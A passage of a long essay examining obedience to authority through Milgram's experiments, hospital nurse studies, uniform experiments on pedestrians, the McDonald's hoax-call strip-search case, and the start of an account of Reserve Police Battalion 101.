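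Interviews recorded just after Milgram's sessions suggest that participants neither fully believed in the shocks nor fully disbelieved in them. The sociologists Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 of these interviews, including 46 with people who had gone to the end. According to the British Psychological Society, 72 percent of the obedient participants said at least once that the learner had not really been harmed. Many may have said so because they believed the experimenter's assurance that the shocks caused no lasting damage, not because they thought the machine was a fake. On this reading, like the clerk who pays a fraudster, they did what they were asked partly because an authority had given them a false account of the act.

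### The case for the agentic state

Milgram described the agentic state as one in which people still notice what they are doing, and may hate it, but no longer feel that the decision is theirs. His participants' distress is therefore weaker evidence against the theory than critics often suppose. Fred Prozi, for example, carried on after the experimenter accepted responsibility, and he seems to have believed that the experimenter was answerable for the shocks even though giving them distressed him.

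The theory predicts more obedience where responsibility is easier to pass on. Almost everyone stayed to the end in the version where a confederate worked the switches, which fits this prediction. In an Australian experiment from 1974, Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann found that 54 percent of people who only relayed the orders obeyed fully, compared with 28 percent of those who had to carry them out. In the interviews, just under 60 percent of the obedient participants said they had been following instructions, though people also say this when they want to avoid blame.

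To get around such excuses, the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and colleagues (2016) used an indirect measure. People tend to perceive the result of an action as following sooner when they choose the action freely than when someone forces it on them. Psychologists call this effect temporal binding and use it as a sign of how strongly people feel that they caused the result. Caspar's team tested volunteers in pairs who took turns as agent and victim. In one group, the agent could earn money by taking it from the victim, and in another, by giving the victim a real electric shock. In some trials agents chose freely, and in others the experimenter stood beside them and told them what to do. When under orders, agents perceived a longer interval between pressing the key and hearing the sound that followed.

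In *Obedience induces agentic shifts* (2024), Akyüz, Marien and colleagues repeated the financial version with changes that brought it closer to Milgram's experiment. Participants were never victims themselves, so they had nothing to avenge, and recorded instructions replaced the experimenter. The average estimate was 370 milliseconds under orders and 348 when participants chose freely. The order of the free and forced trials made no difference.

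This is good evidence that taking orders changes how an action feels, but much weaker evidence that the change explains obedience. The estimates lengthened just as much when the order was to leave the victim's money alone, so the effect seems to come from having no choice rather than from doing harm. It may also be a result of obeying, not a cause of it. Akyüz and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly test Milgram's findings, and they did not check whether participants believed the victim was real.

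Milgram's own data pose another difficulty. After the sessions he asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski report that people who had refused held themselves mainly responsible, which fits the theory. But those who had obeyed to the end assigned the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they assigned themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the agentic state, reply that people may have felt quite differently during the session. That is reasonable, but the theory then depends on a feeling that nobody measured at the time.

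The theory also does little to explain why obedience varied so much. Saying that a participant who stopped at 150 volts had left the agentic state only redescribes the refusal.

### The case for engaged followership

The social psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of the pooled analysis of Milgram's versions) think that obedient participants acted out of commitment. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, Haslam and Reicher (2012) argue that people do harm under authority when they identify with authorities who present vicious acts as virtuous. Milgram's volunteers had come to help science. On this view, how far they went depended on whether they identified more with the experimenter, who represented science, or with the learner, who represented ordinary decency.

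This theory can explain why obedience varied between versions of the experiment. The experimenter is a weaker presence on the telephone, while the learner is a stronger presence in the same room as the participant, and stronger still if he is the participant's friend. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, restaged the experiment with actors and also found that the actors' choice to obey or resist tracked how strongly they identified with the experimenter relative to the learner. Milgram's private notes support the theory. He wrote that participants came "to contribute to an important scientific enterprise" and not to form a relationship with the learner.

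Direct tests have given it less support. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, asked people online to choose a negative word, such as "lazy" or "cruel", to describe each of 30 groups in photographs. The first picture showed the Ku Klux Klan and the last showed a family walking in a park, so the task became steadily more unpleasant. Some participants read that the research would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science, which people tend to regard as less scientific.

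Among 198 postgraduates, the neuroscience group completed 22.8 pictures on average and the social science group 18.1. In a broader sample the gap shrank to 27.5 against 25.8, and it vanished when the researchers included everyone, even those who had apparently not understood the task. A third study of 382 people found no difference. Birney and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had raised the standing of social science by then. They had foreseen this possibility and asked participants how important the science in question was, and the two groups gave almost the same rating. That fits the suggestion, but the earlier studies had not included this question, so it is hard to tell whether opinions had changed. Another difficulty is that, in the third study, how worthwhile people thought the research was had almost no correlation with how far they went (.08, where 1 would be a perfect match).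 The correlations were slightly stronger for feeling obliged to the researchers (.15) and for interest in the payment (.16).

In the recorded interviews from Milgram's sessions, only 11 of the 46 obedient participants spontaneously said that they had continued because the experiment was important. *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light* (Dolan, 2016) describes a study of 117 sessions in which both obedient and defiant participants tried to resist the experimenter. Obedient participants who resisted do not look like willing partners, though people can have doubts about a cause they believe in.

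*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy, who checked 136 recordings to see whether participants had carried out the memory test as instructed. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient participants did this throughout. They skipped or spoiled at least one step in 48.4 percent of their sequences, compared with 30.6 percent for participants who later quit. Their most common error was reading the next question over the learner's screams, which made it impossible for him to answer. The experimenter rarely corrected them.

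People committed to memory research should care whether the learner could hear the question. Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the scientific setting had broken down, leaving people under something closer to coercion. The comparison with quitters is weaker evidence than it looks, because errors became more common as the protests grew louder, and the quitters had left before the worst of them. Stress could also explain the errors among people who sincerely believed in the study. Still, the recordings show that people kept obeying the experimenter long after their work had stopped making scientific sense.

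### Whether orders work better than reasons

Supporters of engaged followership rely heavily on how participants responded to the experimenter's four prods. They argue that if people were simply obeying orders, the clearest order should have worked best. Only the last prod, "You have no other choice", is unmistakably an order. According to Uzelac and Yang, a 2011 analysis by Burger and colleagues found that participants became less likely to comply as the prods became more forceful. Grzyb and Dolinski agree that participants consistently refused the fourth.

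But participants heard the fourth prod only after they had resisted the first three, so anyone who was easy to sway had already complied. The prod was also false, since the experimenter had told participants that they could leave, and it may have reminded them of this. Grzyb and Dolinski add that a polite request from someone in charge often works as an order. An employee whose manager says "could you finish this today" usually takes it as an instruction.

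In 2014, Alexander Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney tried to remove the first of these problems by giving different participants different prods in an online task like the one with the photographs. The University of Queensland (2014) reported that the most successful prod was an appeal to the value of the science, not an order. Grzyb and Dolinski object that nobody in that study hurt anyone or faced an authority in person, so it may reveal more about what keeps people going through a tedious online task.

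When Haslam and colleagues pooled Milgram's versions, the instruction to raise the voltage had the largest effect of any factor they examined. People followed it switch after switch, usually without any prod. Telling people who openly refused that they had no choice did not work, but this doesn't show that instructions are unimportant. An authority may do best by giving routine instructions in a setting where people expect them and avoiding open confrontation.

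The experimenter sometimes departed from his script to add arguments of his own, which is one reason Grzyb and Dolinski doubt that participants were eager followers. But he mostly argued with people who were already hesitating, and he seldom had to show that shocking a man for forgetting a word was good.

### An authority whose purpose people do not share

The two theories disagree most clearly about cases where people accept an authority but don't care about its aims. If the agentic state explains obedience, the aim should matter little, because people hand over responsibility to someone they think has the right to direct them, and a marketing manager may have that right as much as a scientist. If engaged followership explains it, obedience should fall when the purpose is trivial or merely commercial, because people have less to identify with.

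Grzyb, Dolinski and colleagues (2025) tested this fairly directly in *Doubting the power of prestige*. They described the experiment to some participants as scientific research and to others as marketing, and held it either at a university or elsewhere. Neither the purpose nor the place made a significant difference, and obedience stayed close to the levels Milgram found. The French game show supports the same conclusion, since contestants obeyed a television host at least as readily as Milgram's volunteers obeyed a scientist.

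Both results count against the view that people obeyed because they cared about science in particular. They don't fully refute engaged followership, because contestants may have identified with the show, and participants in a marketing test may have wanted to be useful to whoever was paying them. But if nearly any purpose can explain obedience, the theory loses much of its content and comes close to the claim that people cooperate with whoever runs the activity they have joined. High obedience in every group would also make differences between the groups hard to detect.

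Many people find it very hard to defy someone to his face, and this simpler explanation may account for part of what both theories try to explain. Grzyb and Dolinski cite the philosopher Raphael Künstler's comparison of Milgram's versions. Average obedience was about 55 percent in versions where participants had to clash directly with the experimenter to stop, and about 11 percent in versions where they didn't. The versions differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't establish that the need for a clash caused the difference. Dolinski and Grzyb's own account is similar. They think participants were caught between two things they wanted to avoid, hurting the learner and letting down the experimenter, who had paid them and gone to some trouble. Neither explanation requires participants to give up responsibility or to believe in the research.

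On any of these accounts, the experimenter did not have to win people over to the act itself. Engaged followership implies a limit on his power, because he could draw only on commitments people already had. It is unclear how tight that limit is, because people were probably indifferent to the purposes of the marketing test and the game show. Neither tested whether people would follow orders that served a cause they opposed from the start, which is where the two theories would differ most.

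## Nurses and a doctor's telephone order

Milgram's volunteers were doing an unfamiliar task in an unfamiliar place. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues wanted to know how people behave in their own jobs, so they studied hospital nurses, who took doctors' orders every day and had written rules about which orders to accept. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the study in detail.

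A member of the research team telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, who did not know the call was part of a study. He called himself Dr. Smith, from the psychiatry department, and asked each nurse to check the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten. The researchers had invented the drug and put it there. The maximum daily dose on its label was 10 milligrams. Dr. Smith told the nurse to give 20 milligrams to a patient, Mr. Jones. He said he was very short of time but would reach the ward in about ten minutes and sign for the drug then.

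The nurse had several good reasons to refuse. Hospital rules did not allow nurses to give medication on a telephone order, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list. The dose was twice the printed limit. The nurse had never met Dr. Smith and could not confirm that he was a doctor.

The pills contained only sugar. A hidden observer stopped the nurse on the way to the patient, and the trial also ended if the nurse began to contact another professional or if ten minutes passed. Within about half an hour, a researcher interviewed the nurse and explained the study.

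Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, and only one asked who Dr. Smith was and why he was on the ward. With so few nurses, the true rate could be from about 78 to 99 percent, and some might have turned back at the bedside. Still, this is much more obedience than Milgram got by telephone, when nine of 40 participants went to the end. The nurses heard no screams, and giving a patient a pill was part of their normal work.

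### What other nurses said they would do

The researchers also described the situation to 21 student nurses and 12 graduate nurses at another hospital and asked what they would do. All 21 students and 10 of the 12 graduates said they would not give the drug.

These answers make the study much better evidence of a gap between attitudes and behavior. The compliance of 21 nurses doesn't by itself show what nurses thought they ought to do. They may have regarded label limits as rough guidance and telephone orders as harmless, and acted on those views. The questionnaire makes that unlikely, because almost everyone who considered the call in advance expected to refuse. Including students in the questionnaire doesn't explain the contrast, since only two of the 12 graduates expected to comply, while 21 of the 22 nurses who received the call did.

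The comparison has weaknesses. The two groups were different people in different hospitals, and those who answered the questionnaire had no impatient doctor on the line. They may also have given the answer that made them look good. The written description also drew their attention to the overdose, whereas about half of the nurses who complied said afterward that they had not noticed it.

Predictions about Milgram's experiment raise the same problem. In *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, Blass (1999) reports that the psychologist Don Mixon read people different versions of Milgram's procedure and asked them what would happen. Nobody predicted full obedience when the description made the danger to the learner clear, but 90 percent did when it played the danger down. People who underestimate obedience may therefore be picturing a more obviously harmful situation than the one participants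 faced.

This explains some of Hofling's contrast, but probably not all of it. Roughly ten nurses did notice the overdose and went ahead, which nearly everyone in the other group said they would not do. People also seem reluctant to revise their predictions about themselves. Simply Psychology reports a 2025 study by Mazzocco and colleagues in which 414 adults read an account of Milgram's experiment and predicted how people would behave. They expected less obedience than Milgram found, and less from themselves than from others. Telling half of them the original 65 percent figure did not significantly change what they predicted for themselves.

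### A drug the nurses knew

In 1977, Rank and Jacobson published a similar study with a very different result. They telephoned 18 hospital nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium, a common sedative. The caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only two of the 18 prepared to give the overdose.

That is 11 percent, with an interval from about 3 to 33 percent, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference from Hofling's 95 percent. But Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once.

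The drug's familiarity is a plausible explanation. Nurses who gave Valium regularly would know a normal dose without reading the label, so fewer of them would overlook the excess. They would also have less reason to assume that the doctor knew something they didn't. With Astroten, the nurses had only the label to check the doctor's order against. One of Milgram's participants, an electrical engineer whom he called Jan Rensaleer, refused at 255 volts on grounds similar to familiarity with the drug. When the experimenter assured him that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage, Rensaleer replied that he had had shocks himself and knew what they did to people.

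Colleagues could also have made a large difference, because a second nurse might spot the error, or agree that the order looked wrong and share the blame for refusing. Hofling's nurses had little opportunity to ask anyone, and the observer ended the trial if a nurse tried.

The doctor's familiar name is harder to fit into this explanation. Nurses have more reason to obey a doctor they know than a stranger, so using a familiar name should have raised compliance if it had any effect. But a nurse who knows a doctor may also find it easier to question him, or may notice that the request is out of character.

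Three features, each present or absent, make eight possible versions of the call, and the two studies tested only two. To find out which features mattered, researchers would have to test at least some of the others, such as an unfamiliar drug with colleagues at hand. The effects of the features may also depend on each other, since a colleague is less help with a drug that nobody on the ward has heard of. Nurses' attitudes to doctors may also have changed in the eleven years between the two publications.

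Rank and Jacobson concluded that nurses who know a drug's dangers and can interact normally will not give an overdose merely because a doctor orders it. Their result supports this, at least for the combination of conditions they tested, which is probably closer to an ordinary day on a ward than Hofling's was. Hofling's result is more informative about what a dishonest caller could do, since someone who wanted to misuse a doctor's authority would choose the night shift and an unfamiliar drug.

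### Real orders that clinicians doubted

Both studies used staged calls. For *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) instead sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses, asking them to recall the last time they had carried out or refused an inappropriate order from a doctor that they felt might harm the patient. The nurses who had complied did not differ significantly from those who had refused in background or in the circumstances of the order.

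The two groups did assign responsibility for the possible harm differently, in a way that fitted Milgram's theory of the agentic state. But the nurses made these judgments afterward, and those who had complied had a reason to place the responsibility elsewhere. *The Obedience Experiments*, a review of research in Milgram's tradition, describes a replication by Mantell and Panzarella in which participants' later judgments of responsibility did not predict whether they had obeyed.

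Experiments that change who is responsible before participants act avoid this problem. Meeus and Raaijmakers told participants to make discouraging remarks to a job applicant who was taking a test, until the applicant failed and lost the job. According to the same review, 83 and 91 percent obeyed in the two standard versions, but fewer did when the researchers told them they were legally responsible for their actions. This may show that participants feared being sued more than they felt morally responsible, though either could affect a nurse.

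It is hard to establish how often clinicians now carry out orders they doubt. Patient records may show that harm occurred but not that someone had misgivings beforehand, so most of the evidence comes from surveys. *Survey Suggests Disrespectful Behaviors Persist in Healthcare* describes a late 2021 survey of healthcare workers about intimidation and disrespect at work, conducted by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American nonprofit. Becker's Hospital Review's *13 ways to address disrespectful behaviors in healthcare* reports that 42 percent of the 1,047 respondents were nurses and 37 percent were pharmacists. According to Patient Safety Solutions, 47 percent had felt pressured to accept an order, dispense a product or give a drug despite concerns about its safety. Thirty-five percent had had concerns about an order but assumed that it was correct, much like the nurses who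 noticed the Astroten overdose. The survey does not show how many doubtful orders the respondents carried out, and it probably attracted people who had experienced disrespect.

Violato, King and Bulut (2020) surveyed 67 students in Canada for *A multi-method exploratory study of health professional students' experiences with compliance behaviours*. Ninety-one percent said they had followed an authority's instruction they believed was wrong, because they felt unable to contradict the person. Two thirds had at some time followed instructions because they did not expect to be held responsible for the outcome, and about half had suffered negative consequences for speaking up. However, only two of the 67 were studying nursing and five medicine, and it is not very surprising that a student would follow one mistaken instruction during years of training.

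Simulations show what clinicians do, though with no real patient at risk. Simply Psychology considers a 2020 simulation study by Delaloye and colleagues the most trustworthy evidence on this question. An actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong heart drug during a simulated resuscitation of a child, and half of the 48 medical teams followed the order. Teams complied more often when their members challenged each other poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. Some teams may not have realized that the drug was wrong, so the result doesn't measure how often teams obey orders they doubt.

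Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, tested whether students would challenge a senior doctor who kept trying and failing to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin. The students had practiced speaking up in an emergency about two weeks earlier, but only 38 of 59 challenged the doctor directly. The other 21 may have asked a question or made a mild suggestion, which the researchers did not count as a challenge.

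None of this gives a current equivalent of Hofling's 95 percent. Hospitals have also changed their rules for verbal orders and now train staff to question them, so his figure is a poor guide to how nurses would respond to the same call today.

### Knowing, deceived or routine

Interviews with Hofling's nurses suggest that not all of them knowingly put a patient at risk because a doctor told them to, although they are often cited as having done so.

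All of the nurses who complied were deceived about who was calling, but a real Dr. Smith would have had no more right to order the drug by telephone, and the overdose would have been just as large. About half also failed to notice the dose. For them, following a doctor's instructions had probably become routine, and the urgency of the call left little time to reconsider. Kazaoka, Ohtsuka and Ueno (2007), in *Why nurses make medication errors*, compared nurses and students in a simulation and concluded that nurses become less likely to confirm medication requests as their years of service increase.

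The nurses who noticed the dose thought it must be safe if a doctor had ordered it. They had let the doctor judge what was good for the patient, so they were not acting against their own judgment of that. They did knowingly break the rule against telephone orders, explaining that doctors gave such orders all the time and became seriously annoyed when nurses refused. The students in the Canadian survey, and the nurses who told Krackow and Blass about orders they had carried out, are better examples of people who obeyed despite thinking the order was wrong.

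Whether the doctor persuaded the nurses who noticed the dose depends on what kind of authority he had. His supposed expertise led them to believe that 20 milligrams was safe. Milgram thought that medical authority rested on expertise, unlike the authority he was studying, which rested on a perceived right to control someone else's behavior. Yet the nurses in Krackow and Blass's study, including those who had refused, saw doctors' power mainly as a right to give orders. The two kinds of authority are hard to separate in practice, and Milgram later accepted that his experimenter had both. In either case, Dr. Smith explained only why he was in a hurry and gave no reason to think that the dose was safe.

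### Whether trusting the doctor was reasonable

Nurses are usually right to trust a doctor's order. Doctors generally know more about the drug and often about the patient, and most of their orders are presumably correct. A nurse who demanded a justification for each order would delay treatment, sometimes dangerously. Deferring can also help in an emergency. Violato and colleagues cite research by Delaloye which found that deferring let clinicians concentrate on a single task.

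Mixon defended Milgram's participants in a similar way, arguing that they trusted the experimenter's assurance that nobody would come to harm. Blass quotes a reviewer, Hamilton, who replied by comparing the participants to employees who make an unsafe product because they can't believe their company would endanger its customers. Such employees may deserve less blame than people who knowingly do harm, but the customers are in the same danger.

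The defense is strongest for a nurse who sees an unusual dose and knows doctors sometimes have good reasons to exceed a limit. It is weaker here, because a nurse can trust doctors in general and still question an order that contradicts the label. Asking would have taken a few minutes, and Dr. Smith was supposedly about to arrive anyway.

Asking questions doesn't always help, however. *Staffers often dismissed when they voice safety concerns* reports that ISMP has warned that healthcare workers who raise a concern are too easily convinced it is unfounded, often by a competent colleague who explains it away without intimidating them. This involves persuasion, but only the few people who ask need to be persuaded, and a brief explanation can be enough because they already trust the person giving it.

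Hofling's nurses also could not count on the doctor to take responsibility afterward, because they had only a promise of a signature from a man whose name they could not check. *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* reports interviews with nurses about the criminal prosecution of a nurse for a medication error. One described a doctor who had ordered a drug verbally and did not want to admit it after the patient's blood pressure fell. Some said they no longer accepted any verbal orders.

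## Uniforms, titles and a false policeman on the telephone

Hofling's nurses worked in a hospital, where people who call themselves doctors usually are doctors, but pedestrians who get an order from a stranger on a city street have little to go on except how the person looks. In experiments published in 1974, the psychologist Leonard Bickman had men order passers-by in Brooklyn to do small things, and varied what the men wore.

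### Bickman's guard

In the study Bonsor describes in *Situational Factors Research (OCR GCSE Psychology)*, four men of similar build approached 153 adult pedestrians. Each man dressed as a civilian in a sports jacket and tie, a milkman in white with a load of bottles, or a guard in a police-style uniform with a badge but no gun. He told the pedestrian to pick up a bag for him, give a stranger a dime for a parking meter, or move away from a bus stop because standing there was against the law.

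Vaia's *Bickman Obedience Study* gives these percentages for the people who obeyed:

| Order | Guard | Milkman | Civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a bag | 82 | 64 | 36 |
| Give a stranger a dime | 89 | 57 | 33 |
| Move away from the bus stop | 56 | 21 | 20 |

The averages over the three orders are about 76 percent for the guard, 47 for the milkman and 30 for the civilian. Other accounts give different figures, such as 38, 14 and 19 percent in Put This On's *The Roots And Perception Of Police Uniforms* (2020). These lower figures may be numbers of people that somebody copied as percentages. They would roughly match Vaia's averages if the groups had about 50, 30 and 64 people, a total of 144, which is close to Bickman's 153.

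On either set of figures, people obeyed the guard at least twice as often as the civilian. Bonsor reports that this difference was statistically significant, while the difference between the milkman and the civilian was not. If participants were split evenly, each percentage in the table is based on only about 17 people, so the variation between orders could be chance. If the variation is real, it is a little surprising that more people paid for somebody else's parking than moved away from the bus stop, because a guard has a better claim to give the second order. Some people may have stayed at the stop because they were waiting for a bus.

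Bickman also tested whether the guard had to stay and watch. In another part of Brooklyn, a guard or a civilian gave 48 adults the order about the dime, then either stood nearby or walked away before they had done anything. People again obeyed the guard more often, and his leaving made no detectable difference, though with about a dozen people in each group, only a very large effect would have shown up. Milgram's participants obeyed much less often once the experimenter had left the room. But in Bickman's study the stranger who needed the dime was presumably still standing there, and handing over a coin takes a few seconds, whereas Milgram's participants had to keep deciding to press the next switch.

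In a third part of the study, students read descriptions of 29 situations, including the three from the street. They did not rate the guard as significantly more legitimate than the other men. Another 189 students, at Smith College in Massachusetts, predicted what they and other people would do, and expected less obedience to the guard than Bickman had observed. Students may think differently from Brooklyn pedestrians. If they don't, many of the pedestrians obeyed the guard even though, on reflection, they would have said he had no more right than a milkman to give the order.

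### A coin for the parking meter

In 1984, the psychologist Brad Bushman reused the parking-meter order and asked people afterward why they had paid. A man dressed as a firefighter, in a business suit, or in shabby clothes gave the order to 150 pedestrians. According to the NZ Herald, 82 percent of people obeyed the firefighter, 50 percent the man in the suit, and 45 percent the man in shabby clothes. If the groups were equal in size, the confidence interval for the firefighter's lead over the man in the suit runs from about 14 to 48 percentage points.

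The suit made little or no difference, so people were not simply deferring to someone who looked important. In *Dressed to Influence*, Damon even found that participants followed directions more accurately when the experimenter dressed casually. Damon suggests that professional dress may have made them anxious, or that people have come to accept casual dress since the 1980s.

People also obeyed the firefighter faster. Behaviour Change's *you are what you wear* (2014), a student blog post, reports that 85 percent complied within 30 seconds, compared with under a quarter for the other two men. These percentages must be shares of those who complied, since only 82 percent obeyed the firefighter at all. People over 30 complied more often than younger people, and men and women did not differ significantly.

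Those who paid when the firefighter asked commonly said they did it because he told them to. Those who paid when either of the other two asked more often said it was the right thing to do, which is endorsement. Yet nearly half of the pedestrians paid when a shabby man asked, so many of those who paid when the firefighter asked would probably have helped anyway. They may have seen the uniform and not bothered to decide whether the stranger deserved the money. Or they may have decided as the others did, and afterward mentioned the most striking thing about the encounter.

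Bushman repeated the study in St. Louis in 1988 with a woman giving the order. Behaviour Change (2014) reports that 72 percent of people complied when she wore a uniform, 48 percent when she wore business clothes, and 52 percent when she dressed as a panhandler. The pattern of reasons was less clear than in the earlier study, because unquestioned obedience was the most common explanation for both the uniform and the business clothes, even though the business clothes had not increased compliance.

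### Why few people check

A uniform lets people presume that the wearer is entitled to give orders. To check, a pedestrian would have to find out whether the man was really a firefighter and whether firefighters may order strangers to pay for parking. Hardly anyone would do this over a dime. Not asking is usually harmless, as with doctors' orders. But people seem to apply the presumption loosely, since parking meters have nothing to do with a firefighter's job.

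Another possible reading of these results is that the pedestrians were not really obeying, but thought that a firefighter would make such an odd request only for a good reason. Police1, a trade publication for police officers, describes an experiment in which people rated models as more competent, reliable, intelligent and helpful when they wore a police uniform than when they wore street clothes. A pedestrian who trusts the man's judgment in this way has formed a belief about the act, as did the nurses who assumed that Dr. Smith's dose must be safe. Bickman's orders also came with reasons. The man at the bus stop cited the law, and the man with the bag explained, if necessary, why he could not pick it up himself. The guard, the milkman and the civilian all gave the same reasons, so the reasons alone can't explain why people obeyed the guard more, but people may have believed them more readily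 when the guard gave them.

Police1 also reports that drivers made far fewer illegal turns when someone in a police-style uniform stood near the corner, even though the uniform was not the local force's and had no badge. Nobody gave those drivers an order. They probably wanted to avoid a ticket, and a similar fear of punishment may partly explain why people obeyed Bickman's guard.

These experiments can't show whether a uniform would get people to do anything they would regret. Obeying meant giving up a dime or walking a few steps, and still 44 percent of the people the guard told to leave the bus stop stayed.

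### The restaurant calls

A series of crimes in the United States involved much worse orders. Between 1994 and 2004, according to the Kentucky Court of Appeals in *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn* (2009), an unknown man telephoned McDonald's and other fast-food restaurants and pretended to be a police officer. He got managers, employees and outsiders to strip-search people and, in some cases, to sexually assault them. He succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone. The Associated Press reported in *Hoax involving strip-search calls crosses country* that he sometimes posed as a company official instead. He relied on a false title and a story, with no uniform to show and none of the software that fraudsters now use to copy executives' voices.

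The best-documented call came on April 9, 2004, to the McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky. The caller told Donna Summers, an assistant manager, that he was investigating the theft of a purse at the restaurant, and described a female suspect. Summers thought the description fitted Louise Ogborn, an 18-year-old employee who had just finished a shift. The caller also claimed to have the store manager on another line, according to ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006). This claim made the call look like company business as well as police business. At the caller's instruction, Summers told Ogborn that she could either submit to a search in the office or be arrested and searched at the police station, which made the office search look like the kinder option.

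Summers searched Ogborn and took away her clothes, her phone and her other belongings. Ogborn objected throughout and asked to leave. Kim Dockery, another assistant manager, gave her an apron to cover herself and went back to work. The caller then asked for a man to guard Ogborn. Jason Bradley, a cook, spoke to the caller for a few minutes, told Summers that the situation was unacceptable, and went back to work. Next the caller had Summers send for her fiancé, Walter Nix, who did not work at the restaurant. Nix followed the caller's instructions for nearly two hours and sexually assaulted Ogborn.

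After Nix left, Summers brought in Thomas Simms, a maintenance man. Simms refused to comply and told Summers what the caller had asked him to do. She phoned the store manager, who had been asleep and was not on any other line. By then Ogborn had been in the office for more than three hours.

### Who obeyed and who refused

Summers told ABC News that she had believed the caller was a police officer and that she was doing the right thing. If so, she was deceived, like the clerk who pays a fraudster, but unlike the clerk she was also wrong about what the real authority could order. A real police officer would have had no authority to tell a restaurant manager to strip an employee. The caller probably did not have to argue her into that second mistake. The court noted that McDonald's trained its staff to cooperate with the police and did not tell them that someone was exploiting this. Summers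 did not know until later what Nix had done, because she was mostly out of the room running the restaurant.

Nix testified that he thought he was following an officer's orders and that he felt the caller "had control of his mind". A court had already sentenced him to five years in prison, so he had less to gain by saying this, though he still had reason to want people to believe it. An inquiry about a purse could not have made a sexual assault look like police work. We can't tell how far Nix was obeying the caller and how far he was using the caller as an excuse.

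Ogborn should not be counted as obedient in the same sense. McDonald's argued that she had consented to the search to clear her name and keep her job. The court disagreed, pointing out that she had no clothes, had a guard between her and the door, and faced the real authority of her supervisors as well as the false authority of the caller. By deceiving Summers, the caller had gained the use of Summers's real authority over Ogborn.

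Bradley and Simms both spoke to the caller directly, as Nix did, so his manner on the telephone did not sway everyone. Both seem to have objected to what he wanted done without first establishing who he was. They also came to the situation late, and met a naked, frightened colleague and an outrageous request all at once. Summers had begun by answering questions about a theft and had agreed to each further step, much as Milgram's participants moved up one switch at a time. She also could not conclude that the caller was a fraud without facing what she had already done to Ogborn, whereas Bradley and Simms had nothing to defend.

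Bradley refused to take part, but the abuse continued because the caller asked for somebody else. Simms told Summers exactly what the caller had asked him to do, which led her to check the story. The claim about the store manager had helped make the caller believable, and one telephone call disproved it.

Craig Annunziata, a lawyer who had defended about 20 restaurant franchisees in such cases, told CBS News that managers naturally want to help once they are convinced that a police officer or a superior is on the phone. The psychologist Jeff Gardere suggested to ABC News that the caller chose fast-food restaurants because their staff follow set procedures for everything and don't know what to do when something falls outside them.

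### Warnings that staff did not recall

McDonald's manual prohibited staff from searching anyone and warned that no real police force would ask them to, according to the company's statement in ABC News' *McDonald's Response*. But none of the Mount Washington employees ABC News interviewed remembered seeing the warning.

Ogborn sued, and a jury awarded her about $1.1 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld both awards. It found that the evidence supported the conclusions that McDonald's management had consciously decided not to train or warn restaurant staff about the calls, and that proper warnings would have stopped the calls from succeeding. The second conclusion is plausible, but nobody had tested it. Although Summers had taken a plea deal on a criminal charge for her part, the jury awarded her damages too, because McDonald's had failed to warn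 her. The appeals court reduced her punitive damages from $1 million to $400,000, as the ABA Journal reported in *Appeals Court OKs $5M in Punitives for Victim of Phone Hoax*.

The courts dismissed the claims against McDonald's, however, in a lawsuit over a 2003 call to a franchised restaurant in Hinesville, Georgia. According to Trial Ad Notes (2006), the company said it had warned the franchisee, who replied that neither the warnings nor the updated manual had arrived. Overlawyered's *strip search hoax*, a collection of posts from a blog hostile to such lawsuits, says McDonald's sent warnings to its franchises in 1999 and 2001.

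### The calls that failed

The expert witnesses in Ogborn's case agreed that the hoaxes worked because people have a strong instinct to obey perceived authority. The number of successful calls is poor evidence for this because nobody knows how many restaurants the caller tried. Thirty successes would mean that three quarters of managers obeyed if he tried 40 restaurants, but only one in a hundred if he tried 3,000. According to Overlawyered, he would call dozens of restaurants until someone believed him. A manager who hung up had little reason to tell the police, while a successful call could lead to arrests and lawsuits. Some successful calls probably went unreported too, out of embarrassment, but that seems unlikely to make up for all the unreported failures.

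A caller who can keep dialing can succeed even if most people refuse. Suppose one manager in twenty would obey him, and each call is independent. The chance that 30 managers all refuse is 0.95^30, or about 21 percent, so he has about a 79 percent chance of finding at least one who obeys. Police in Massachusetts were looking for a man who had called three Wendy's restaurants near Boston in a single day. After Bradley refused in Mount Washington, the caller did much the same thing inside one building by asking Summers for someone else.

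## Reserve Police Battalion 101

On July 13, 1942, a German police major ordered about 500 men under his command to round up and kill most of the Jews in the Polish village of Józefów. He offered to excuse men who did not feel up to it, but only about a dozen accepted at once. Historians agree that the others were not acting under threat of death, but disagree about whether the men thought the killing was right.

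### The men and the massacre

Reserve Police Battalion 101 belonged to the Order Police, Germany's uniformed police, which filled its reserve units with men the army considered too old for the front. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reports that their average age was 39. Most came from Hamburg, and over 60 percent were working-class, many of them dock workers and truck drivers. About a quarter of the rank and file belonged to the Nazi Party, but all had grown up before the party took power, in one of the German cities where it had the least support. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was a 53-year-old career policeman whom the men called "Papa Trapp".

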